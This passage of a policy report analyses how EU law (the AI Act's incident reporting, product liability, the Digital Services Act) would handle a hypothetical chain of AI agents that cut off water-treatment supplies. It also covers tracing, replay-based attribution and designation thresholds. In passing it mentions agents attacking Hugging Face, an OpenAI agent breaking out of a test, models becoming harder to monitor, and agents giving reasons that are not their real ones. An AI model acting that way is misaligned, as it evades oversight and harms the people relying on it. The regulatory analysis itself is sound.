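| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
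| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report, with no fixed date | Updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

These are maximum periods, and each begins only when a company learns of the incident. B's complaint to D might take three weeks, because the utilities first have to work out that their agent cancelled the orders and B then has to trace the message. A report from D on day 23 would still be on time. A might learn of the case from a newspaper report that does not mention its model. If D's agent ran on a model from company F that stays below the compute threshold, F would have no duty to report.

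The utilities have reporting duties under a different law, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2. It requires suppliers of drinking water to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The wrong tank figures probably qualify, since NIS2 covers events that compromise the integrity of data. These reports go to national cybersecurity authorities, which may know nothing about AI agents.

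**Company C.** C caused the error but does not have to report it under the AI Act, because it provides neither a model nor an AI system. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report since 11 September 2026, but only vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, and a mistake with units is neither. If an attacker had tampered with the tool, C would have had to send a warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

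If B's agent is high-risk, the same event can therefore produce nine reports: two from B, five from the utilities, one each from A and D, and none from C. They go to at least three kinds of authority, and Article 73 does not require a common reference number linking them. If B's agent is not high-risk, seven of these reports remain, and the national authority that supervises B receives none of them.

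The Act tries to limit duplicate reports in one case. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it only has to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. This saves work, but details of other incidents go to a different regulator from the one that supervises the AI.

If all this had happened in December 2026, there would have been even fewer reports, because Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Model providers' duty to report already applies, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that while the Hugging Face attack was reportable, future incidents may not be.

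An engineer at C might still be able to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, because C supplies D. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance on Article 73 to give whistleblowers, researchers and civil society a similarly clear way to report.

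### Finding the agent and the step that failed

A supervisor that received all nine reports would still have to work out what happened, and the evidence may not last. Until B has told the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to alter its system in a way that could affect a later investigation, and the draft guidance counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. C has no such duty, and D has it only if its agent is also high-risk. C will want to go back to litres the same day, which is right for safety but may leave no working copy of the faulty version.

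#### Logs, traces and identifiers

Each company's log records only its own part of the incident. Software engineers connect such records with a trace. The program that starts a task gives it a random number and sends the number with every request, and each program that handles the task writes the number in its log. If the first utility's agent had done this, investigators could search five sets of logs for one number and put the entries in order. Companies routinely trace requests this way inside their own systems, but tracing across companies works only if every company passes the number on, keeps its logs long enough and gives them to investigators.

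A trace shows the order of events but may not show whose agent took part. An agent identifier would show this by labelling each agent with the company responsible for it. The identifier has to be hard to forge, for example through a digital signature, or an attacker could sign messages in D's name.

A simple trace would fail at the shared note, because the other 39 copies read it later, while working on their own tasks with their own numbers. B would have to store the original number with the note so that anyone who found a cancellation at the fortieth utility could trace it back to the first. Many agents now keep memories between tasks, so this may be the most common way for a trace to fail.

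Traces also record only what an agent did and said, and the reason it gave for an action may not be the real one. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

#### Replay with one component changed

Investigators get the best evidence of cause by restoring every agent to its state just before the failure, changing a single component and seeing whether the failure still occurs. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so investigators need to run each version many times.

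If D's agent accepts the wrong figure in 90% of runs, and B's agent then follows the instruction to cancel in 90% of those, deliveries stop in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs. These figures are invented, as are those in the other rows of this table.

| What the investigators change | D's agent accepts the figure | B's agent obeys | Deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| C's tool reports litres again | No wrong figure to accept | No instruction to obey | 0% |
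| D's agent runs on another model | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| B's agent runs on another model | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| B's agent must ask a person before cancelling | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The four changes lower the failure rate by 81, 54, 9 and 72 percentage points. These reductions add up to 216 points, more than the 81 points to be explained, so they cannot be shares of the blame. In a chain, fixing any one link can prevent the whole failure, so several companies can each truthfully say that another could have stopped it.

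In the replay, a rival's model obeys almost as often as A's, so the fault lies less in A's model than in B's decision to let an agent cancel essential supplies because a stranger's agent told it to. Yet if the investigators removed A's model, B's agent could do nothing and no harm would follow. The but-for test in the draft guidance therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether they replace A's model or remove it, and the draft does not specify which comparison to use.

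Replaying the failure also requires the versions of the models, agent and tool that were in use at the time, and A or D may have retired its model by the time anyone asks. No single authority can demand access to the models, B's agent and C's tool together.

#### How well does automatic attribution work?

An alternative that takes less work is to give the logs to a language model and ask what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this with Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. This is a form of the but-for test. The study compared three methods: showing the model the whole log, taking it through the log step by step, and repeatedly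 halving the log to locate the error.

The best result was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not accurate enough to be useful either.

Later work improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) made the model consider whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. The method found the right step in about 47% of Who&When's automatically generated systems and 29% of its hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model for the task on examples produced by replaying failed runs and inserting faults into successful ones. The models in these studies are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

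All these tests supply a complete log in one place, which nobody has in the water case. An investigator with only B's log would see an instruction from D's agent and a reply complying with it, and would have no way to find C. For now, such tools can suggest where an engineer should look first, but a regulator could not base a fine on them.

### Who pays the victims

Fines go to the state or the EU, so the twelve patients would have to seek compensation through civil law. From 9 December 2026 their main route is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by then. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after that date and expressly covers software, which includes AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied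 it outside a commercial activity, so a victim of a hobbyist's agent may have no manufacturer to sue.

The patients could claim against several companies:

- The fifth utility, if tap water counts as a product, which it probably does. This is the simplest claim because the patients need not know anything about agents.
- B, as manufacturer of the purchasing agent.
- D, as manufacturer of the delivery agent. The tool D chose to connect counts as a component or related service, so D cannot escape by blaming C.
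- C and A, as manufacturers of components, if their component was defective and made the larger product defective. A could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the way B designed the agent.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that users can be expected to combine with it, including through interconnection. This helps in cases involving agents because B, which built its product to take messages from other agents, could foresee that some messages would be wrong.

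If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A patient with a claim of €30,000 can demand the full amount from B, which then has to recover part of it from C or D under national law and their contracts. Split responsibility is therefore much less of a problem for a victim, who needs to prove the case against only one company, than for a supervisor.

The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can then try to disprove it. Companies can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical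 knowledge of the time. This may become a common defence when agents behave in ways their developers did not expect.

This does little for the utilities, because only natural persons can claim under the Directive and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. To recover the cost of emergency supplies and lost income, the utilities have to rely on their contract with B, which may cap B's liability, or prove under national law that someone was at fault.

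The withdrawn proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission put forward in September 2022, concerned claims of that second kind. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led work on it in the European Parliament, is one of the four lawmakers who want such a law after the break-ins of 2026.

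The proposal would have helped the utilities less than its supporters might expect. The right to disclosure covered only high-risk systems, and B's purchasing agent is probably not one. For other systems, courts could presume the causal link only if they found it excessively difficult to prove. The utilities would still have had to show that a particular company was at fault, and C, D and B could each use the replay to blame someone else.

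### Should the companies report together?

Each of the summer's break-ins involved a single developer, yet ECO reported that incident reports did not give the Commission an overall view of them. For the water case, the remedy would be a shared report, or at least separate reports that a supervisor can match to one another.

A workable version could start with each company in the chain sending a short form to a single platform, giving the trace number, the time, the sender, the recipient and the action its agent took. Each company would keep the messages themselves sealed on its own servers. The platform would match the forms and alert any company that appears in someone else's form but has not filed one. D would name C's tool in its form as the source of the tank figure, so C would hear of the problem the day D reported it. Other customers who were reading decilitres as litres might hear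 that day too. The EU already runs a similar system for security flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act, where one report through a single platform reaches both the EU's cybersecurity agency and the responsible national response team.

Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission also receives reports on models under Article 55. It could match the two sets of reports without any new law, but they would still not cover ordinary agents and tools.

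Companies have reasons to resist, since logs can reveal instructions that took months to write, the names of customers and the prices they pay. Rivals such as A and D would also worry about seeing each other's data, partly because competition law limits what they may share. A form with no message content removes most of this problem, though even a list of who deals with whom is commercially sensitive. Privacy is harder to protect, because an agent's messages may contain passport numbers or medical details, and storing them longer for investigations gives thieves more to steal. B's travel agent would therefore suit such a scheme less well than its purchasing agent.

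Companies may also fear that a candid report will be used against them in court. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. That system depends on excluding accidents and crimes, so it suits near misses, such as the 35 utilities that ordered by phone, better than the harm to the fifth utility's patients. It is uncertain how well similar systems would work for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals often conflicted on design and purpose, and that as of July 2025 only the EU and China had made reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

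If five companies share one report, each may wait for another to start it, and the final text may be limited to what all their lawyers can accept. Separate forms avoid the need to agree on wording. To discourage waiting, the law could require the company that sold the agent to the deployer to file within two days, whether or not it knows the cause, and the others to file within two days of the platform's alert. In the water case, the seller would be B, which has the customers' phone numbers but probably has no duty to report under the present rules.

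## The Digital Services Act as a template

In the water case, no company had a duty to look at what all the agents did together. EU law already imposes a duty of roughly that kind on the largest online services, through the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. The DSA covers services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes two tiers of duties. National authorities enforce the general duties that apply to all platforms. "Very large" platforms and search engines also have stricter duties, which the Commission supervises.

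### The duties of a very large service, with ChatGPT as the example

ChatGPT joined the Act's upper tier on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Under Article 33, a service qualifies if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions and also searches the web. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) concludes that designation depends on what a service does, not on what its owner calls it.

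Counting a platform's users is difficult. In 2023 the owner of Stripchat, a porn site, reported about 31 million monthly users in the EU, after removing duplicate visitors and then subtracting another 49% as people who left after viewing one page. The Commission rejected the second deduction, arrived at about 62 million and designated the site. The owner later recalculated and got about 37 million for the same period, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). No binding counting method exists, but in October 2026 the EU's General Court held that the Commission could still reject a company's figure if it gave sufficient reasons.

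ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The central one is in Article 34. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, the service must assess the systemic risks that stem from its design, its functioning or the use people make of it. The article lists:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection and a diverse media;
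- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The service must also examine whether fake accounts or automated use make these risks worse. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA does not require a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover, because the chat function often answers without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 includes in the assessment. They point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service. The same uncertainty would apply to an agent inside ChatGPT that shops or makes bookings for the user.

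Article 35 requires the service to reduce the risks it finds through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The service can change its design, its recommendations or its moderation, and it can cooperate with other platforms. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, Article 36 lets the Commission require one or more services to assess their part in the crisis and take measures, but only if a board of national authorities recommends it. Each company chooses its own measures, which last up to three months and can be extended once.

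Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks the service every year at the company's expense. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to adopt the recommendations or justify not doing so, much like the recipient of a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board. The company has three months after the audit report to publish its risk assessment, so ChatGPT's first one may not be public until 2028.

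Article 40 gives the Commission and the national authority where the company is based access to the service's data. Researchers vetted by a national authority can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Other independent researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

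Article 43 makes the companies pay for their supervision. The fee depends on a company's number of users and is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Meta and TikTok sued, arguing that the method was flawed and the fees disproportionate. The General Court annulled their 2023 fee decisions on 10 September 2025. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* explains that the Commission had attached its method of counting users to the individual decisions, when it should have used a delegated act. The court kept the fees in place for up to 12 months after its judgment becomes final, so that the Commission could correct this.

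Only the Commission can enforce these stricter duties. It shares enforcement of the general ones with the authority in the company's home country, which for ChatGPT is the Irish media regulator.

### What the Commission has done with these powers

By early December 2026 the Commission had designated 28 services. It had opened more than a dozen proceedings and preliminarily found a breach in 20 cases, but it had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

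| Company | Fine | Date | From opening the case to the fine | What the company did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | December 2025 | About 24 months | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of adverts, too little data for researchers |
| Temu | €200 million | May 2026 | About 19 months | Inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress | €550 million | July 2026 | About 28 months | Inadequate risk assessment and mitigation |

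We can therefore learn little from the X case about the systemic-risk duties, on which there was no decision until 2026. X has asked the General Court to annul its fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied on 24 September to support X. The Commission says it has a solid case.

The AliExpress case shows that a company's own assessment can miss risks. The marketplace overstated how well it detected illegal products and did not adequately consider whether its recommendations and adverts spread them, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). The Commission found in tests that many illegal products remained visible, and that AliExpress kept recommending or advertising them until it removed them (Pala, 2026, *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products*).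 AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. The company's yearly audit duty had started well before June 2025, the end of the period the fine covers, so either the auditors missed the problem or their findings did not lead the company to fix it.

Meta identified scam adverts as a risk in each of its first four yearly reports on Facebook and Instagram, and the risk stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to assess or reduce the risk. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That figure does not show how many scams users still saw, and the Commission refers to billions of impressions.

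Cases can also end without a fine. On 30 November, 31 months after proceedings opened, the Commission made Meta's commitments binding. They include a tool for reporting illegal content that users can reach in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*).

Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. The annulled fees support the first point, since the judges objected to the legal form the Commission had chosen. But its caution has left the systemic-risk duties largely untested. In May, Temu paid a fine for its risk assessment, but the Commission did not present its preliminary view on Temu's actual safeguards until the autumn.

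#### The requests about "nudification" apps

On 2 December 2026 the AI Act's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent took effect. The same day, the Commission used the DSA to send information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times (2026). It asked how they keep such apps from spreading, whether they have assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are not a finding that any of the four broke the law.

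The AI Act bans nudification apps, whose makers may be anonymous or far from Europe, while the DSA covers the app stores where people find them. A malicious tool for agents would pose the same problem, and the registry listing it would be the equivalent of the app store. The approach isn't quick, though. The Commission asked both app stores about nudification apps on 10 October 2025, as hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025) reported, and was still asking about them almost 14 months later.

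### Models inside designated services

A company may fall under both the AI Act and the DSA. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI models and systems embedded in a designated platform or search engine come under the DSA's risk-management framework. The company can then presume it has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

Once ChatGPT's new duties apply, OpenAI could try to rely on this presumption, but it would help little. The presumption appears in a recital, which is not binding, and covers only "corresponding" duties. The DSA has no equivalent of the duty to test a model adversarially or to protect it against theft, and an agent breaking out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, is not a risk of running a search engine. OpenAI also sells its models to other companies. If company B built its travel agent on one of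 them, a DSA report on ChatGPT would not cover B's customers. The presumption makes more sense for a model that a social network uses only to rank or summarise posts, where the dangers are mostly those the DSA lists.

The AI Office supervises AI systems inside designated services, but this changes little for ChatGPT. The Office would supervise ChatGPT anyway, because OpenAI built both the model and the product.

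### Which company would the Commission designate?

AI agents interact in several kinds of places, and no single company controls all of them. The Commission would have to decide which kind is equivalent to a very large online platform.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | Does the DSA cover it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hub where agents post or trade | Messages and deals on the hub | An operator's access to the hub | Yes, if it makes users' content public |
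| A registry of tools for agents | Which tools exist and who downloads them | The listing of a faulty tool | Probably, like an app store |
| A payment service | Who pays whom, and how much | A payment | No, but financial supervisors do |
| A service that routes requests to models | Which models agents use | Access through that service | Probably not |

The hub is the obvious choice, and Moltbook would fit the DSA's definition of an online platform. But the DSA defines a "recipient" of a service as a natural or legal person, so Moltbook's agents don't count as recipients, though their owners and people who only read the posts do. A hub for businesses is harder to classify. If a person at the company decides who may join, the hub's content isn't public in the DSA's sense, and the hub isn't an online platform.

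The registry is closest to what the Commission already supervises. In the water case, it could have withdrawn company C's faulty tool for every new customer at once. But a registry's operator can see downloads, not what an agent does afterwards, and D may well have connected C's tool without using one.

The payment service is the least obvious candidate and perhaps the most useful. After the airline strike, company E's payment platform could have detected thousands of agents paying deposits on spare seats within minutes, whichever models they ran on, and slowed those payments. In the water case it would have detected nothing, because cancelling an order involves no payment.

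No single type of company is the right one to regulate in every case, so a law that named only hubs or only registries would miss some of the harm. A functional test like the one the Commission applied to ChatGPT would work better, because it could cover any service where many operators' agents interact and that can cut an operator off.

### Counting agents, operators or transactions

The DSA uses the number of users as a proxy for the harm a service could do. For agents this proxy can fail badly. Suppose company H runs a hub on which the agents of shops, wholesalers and hauliers arrange deliveries. It has 60,000 business customers with five agents each, and each agent concludes 400 deals a day. That makes

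60,000 × 5 × 400 × 30 = 3.6 billion transactions a month.

A hobby site, by contrast, has 50 million users in the EU, each with one agent that makes two small purchases a month, for a total of 100 million purchases. Assume that all agents in the EU conclude 20 billion transactions a month, and that the law designates any service that handles at least 10% of them, by analogy with the Digital Services Act's threshold of a tenth of the EU population.

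| | Company H | Hobby site |
|---|---|---|
| People and businesses using it | 60,000 | 50 million |
| Active agents | 300,000 | 50 million |
| Transactions a month | 3.6 billion | 100 million |
| Share of all agent transactions | 18% | 0.5% |
| Over 45 million users? | No | Yes |
| Over 10% of transactions? | Yes | No |

H has barely a thousandth of the users it would need for designation, yet if it failed for two days, shelves across Europe could start to empty. Counting agents instead of users wouldn't help, because H has only 300,000 agents. The user count is still of some use for the hobby site, where 50 million people could fall for the same scam, so the law could designate a service that passes either test.

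Each measure has its own weakness:

- **Active agents** are easy to multiply. Moltbook's first 1.5 million accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, and one agent may start a hundred copies of itself for a single task.
- **Transactions** depend on the definition. If H settled ten deliveries as one transaction, its count would drop to 360 million, the EU total would drop to 16.76 billion, and H's share would be 2.1%. The Stripchat dispute over one deduction would look simple by comparison.
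- **Share of traffic** requires a total that nobody knows. Population figures are public, but no authority counts what agents do. A fixed number, such as 2 billion transactions a month, avoids this problem but soon goes out of date.

Counting operators would be more reliable than counting agents, and it would matter for enforcement too. In the Commission's case against Temu, for example, the platform penalises individual stores, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), so a trader who loses one store can keep selling through others. A hub that blocked individual agents would have the same problem, and a new agent takes only seconds to create. The DSA already requires marketplaces to collect and check the identity of their traders. A hub for agents would need a similar rule for the people and companies behind the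 agents.

Some cases would need criteria other than numbers. Banking regulators identify the world's most important banks by size, links to other banks, complexity, cross-border activity and how easily others could replace them. Replaceability is the most useful addition for agents. If H's customers could move to another hub within an hour, its failure would matter much less than its 18% share suggests. The Commission could also treat a numerical threshold as a presumption and keep the power to designate smaller services, as the AI Act does for models.

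Given the fee litigation, the Commission would be less open to legal challenge if it adopted any method for counting transactions in a delegated act before using it for designation or fees. The fee itself would need rethinking, because a cap set as a share of net income brings in nothing from a start-up that makes a loss.

### Would the model work for agents?

The best reason to copy the DSA is that it requires a service to assess how its users affect one another. The AI Act does not require anyone to assess the rush for airline seats. A designated hub on which the agents made those bookings would have to consider such a rush as a risk to consumers, and contaminated water as a risk to public health. The list of risks in Article 34 would need to be extended to the supply of goods and the working of markets, where H's failure would do most of its damage.

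Access for outside researchers is another strong point. Researchers who studied Moltbook had to work with public posts and guess which models the agents used. Vetted researchers could ask a designated hub for private messages, or for the operator behind each account. The hub would still have no record of which models the agents used unless it made operators declare them. Privacy would also limit what a hub could release.

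The first drawback of the DSA as a template is its focus on one service at a time. The Commission has handled the cases about illegal products on AliExpress, Temu and Shein separately, yet sellers who lose their listings return under new identities. National authorities also raised this problem in their second annual report on systemic risks, published in July 2026. The DSA has few tools that cover more than one service. Among them are that report, which covers all designated services, and the crisis mechanism, which can address several together. A version of the DSA for agents would have to rely on both much more, because agents can leave one hub and join another faster than sellers can open a new store.

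Cooperation outside the platform sector is also possible. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that in the scam case the Commission wants Meta to exchange warning signs with banks, among others. A hub could also exchange warning signs with payment services such as E.

Self-assessment is a weakness for agents, as it is for adverts, because a company has little reason to find problems that are expensive to fix. But Meta's four reports gave the Commission a written record that the company had known about the risk for years, which would have been hard to prove otherwise. A hub's assessment would be less complete than Meta's, because it could describe the traffic on the hub's own servers but not what the agents did elsewhere with what they had learned there.

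Speed is the most serious problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed three days, while the three fines under the DSA came between 19 and 28 months after the Commission opened the cases. Binding commitments can come sooner, after about 15 months for AliExpress and three and a half months for TikTok's Lite app, but even that is far too slow for such an attack. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but only after a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law, so they would again not cover harm that occurs without anyone breaking a rule.

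The timetable for designation is even less suitable. Every six months, services publish their average user numbers for that period, and they have four months to comply once designated. On that schedule, Moltbook's first risk assessment would have been due long after most of its agents had left. A hub for agents would need some duties from the day it opens, such as keeping its logs and knowing who its operators are, and a full assessment if it grows.

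## The Digital Omnibus and the other ways to extend the Act

Giving agent hubs duties like those in the Digital Services Act would need a new law, but the Commission could close some smaller gaps in the AI Act without one. The table lists the ways to extend the Act from easiest to hardest. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how each provision has read since July 2026.

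| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission, which must involve the AI Board | No fixed time; the guidance on incident reports was 16 months late in December 2026 | Explains existing duties |
| New version of the Code of Practice | Companies and the AI Office; the Commission assesses the result | About nine months for the first version | Companies that sign |
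| Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of national officials that can block it | Five months from published draft to entry into force for the rules on testing models | Procedures and practical detail |
| Delegated act | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block it | Drafting, then usually three to six months | Thresholds, criteria and lists of documents |
| New legislation | Parliament and the Council (the national governments), on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the Omnibus, more than three years for the original Act | Any part of the Act |

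### Guidelines, and the model they left out

Under Article 96, the Commission writes guidelines on how to apply the Act. It can update them on its own initiative or at the request of the AI Office or the member states, and Parliament has no vote. The Omnibus requires the guidelines to also cover the duties of businesses that use high-risk systems. The Commission could therefore use them to explain what such a business must do to oversee an agent, which Gardhouse and colleagues find unclear.

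Guidelines are easy to issue, but the Commission is often slow to finish them. Its guidance on incident reports is already overdue by about twice as long as the whole Omnibus took.

The biological model ESM3 is a good test of what guidelines can fix. Given part of a protein, it predicts the missing sequence, structure or function. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They admit these ratings are subjective, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk.

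The Act's own wording is one reason ESM3 falls outside the rules for general-purpose models. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Act leaves open whether many tasks within one science are enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also supports inclusion, since it lists biological sequences among the kinds of data a model may handle. The examples in Recital 99 point the other way, because they are text, audio, images and video.

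The other obstacle is the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, in which it expects a general-purpose model to generate language and lists models of physical systems as out of scope. The Commission wrote this restriction and can delete it, but Article 96 requires it to involve the Board, although Qureshi and colleagues think it could act alone.

They consider it easiest to designate ESM3 directly as a systemic-risk model and revise the guidelines soon afterwards. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, because the provider could otherwise defend itself by citing a published guideline that put its model outside the rules.

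Revised guidelines might still not be enough, because a court could decide that designing proteins is too narrow to count as general. The smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, may also fall below the guidelines' compute criterion of 10^23 operations, even if the language criterion were removed. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but the developer, EvolutionaryScale, gave roughly that figure for the largest version when it launched ESM3 in 2024.

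Their more robust remedy is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. They also suggest using other laws, for example by adding biological models to the EU's list of goods that need an export licence.

Guidelines can correct a narrow reading by the Commission but cannot remove a condition that lawmakers wrote into the Act. The Commission could state in its guidelines that a systemic risk may arise when a model works with other companies' models, because the definition leaves room for that reading. The guidelines could not cover the rush for airline seats, because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

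The Commission could also use guidelines to promise national authorities a deadline for answering their requests about models. When company B's travel agent revealed passport numbers, the national authority could not test company A's model itself. Article 88 allows it to ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer.

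### The Code and implementing acts

A new version of the Code of Practice could go further than guidelines, because companies can agree to do more than the Act clearly requires.

Before the Omnibus, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Now it only publishes its assessment of the code. The official reason, given in a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies with the law. The change makes codes simpler to revise, but it removes one way to extend them to companies that haven't signed, such as Meta.

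Article 56(9) remains as a fallback. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can adopt an implementing act that sets common rules for the duties of model providers. In theory, the Office could find the present Code inadequate for agents, and the Commission could then write rules for all providers. That would be harsh on the companies that signed voluntarily, and the rules could only implement duties already in the Act.

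Most implementing acts deal with procedure. The Commission published its draft rules on supervising model providers on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026). The rules entered into force on 10 August. An amendment to them could set out how the Office tests two providers' models together, including which confidential results each provider may see.

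### Delegated acts and essential elements

The EU treaties allow a law to give the Commission the power to change its "non-essential elements". Only Parliament and the Council may decide the essential ones, which the EU's Court of Justice describes as rules that require political choices. Who has duties under the AI Act, and which kinds of danger trigger them, would surely count. The Commission must also stay within the specific power that each article gives it. Four of those powers concern models:

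- **Article 51(3):** change the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities.
- **Article 52(4):** specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission uses to designate models.
- **Article 53(5):** set methods for measuring what providers must document, especially computing power and energy.
- **Article 53(6):** amend the lists of what providers must document for the Office and for companies that build on their models.

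Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power itself at any time. The powers over models last until August 2029 and then renew for five years unless either institution objects at least three months before they expire.

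Caputo notes that Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the classification rules in line with the technology. He also thinks counting run-time computing power as "training" would stretch the Act's language quite far. A delegated act could avoid that by adding an indicator of what a model achieves when it has good tools and plenty of time. Company F's popular model, which stays just below the compute threshold, might then count as one of the most capable.

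The Commission could also lower the threshold. At 5 × 10^24 operations, F's model would enter the class automatically, but so would every other general-purpose model above that level, including those that nobody uses for agents.

### The Omnibus as a test of legislation

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The European Parliament adopted its position at first reading, the earliest stage at which it can agree with the Council. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for the listed high-risk uses would have started to apply.

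The Omnibus moved quickly largely because of the deadline. Without it, companies would have had to meet requirements before the technical standards were ready, and some countries had not yet set up their authorities. A law on agents would have no such deadline. The original Act took from April 2021 to August 2024, which is probably a better guide to how long a law that creates new duties would take.

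**What the AI Office gained.** Besides the new division of work with national authorities, the Omnibus gave the Office a fuller set of powers over the AI systems it supervises:

- It can make a company's commitments binding and must publish such decisions.
- It can reclaim the cost of its work from a company that broke the rules.
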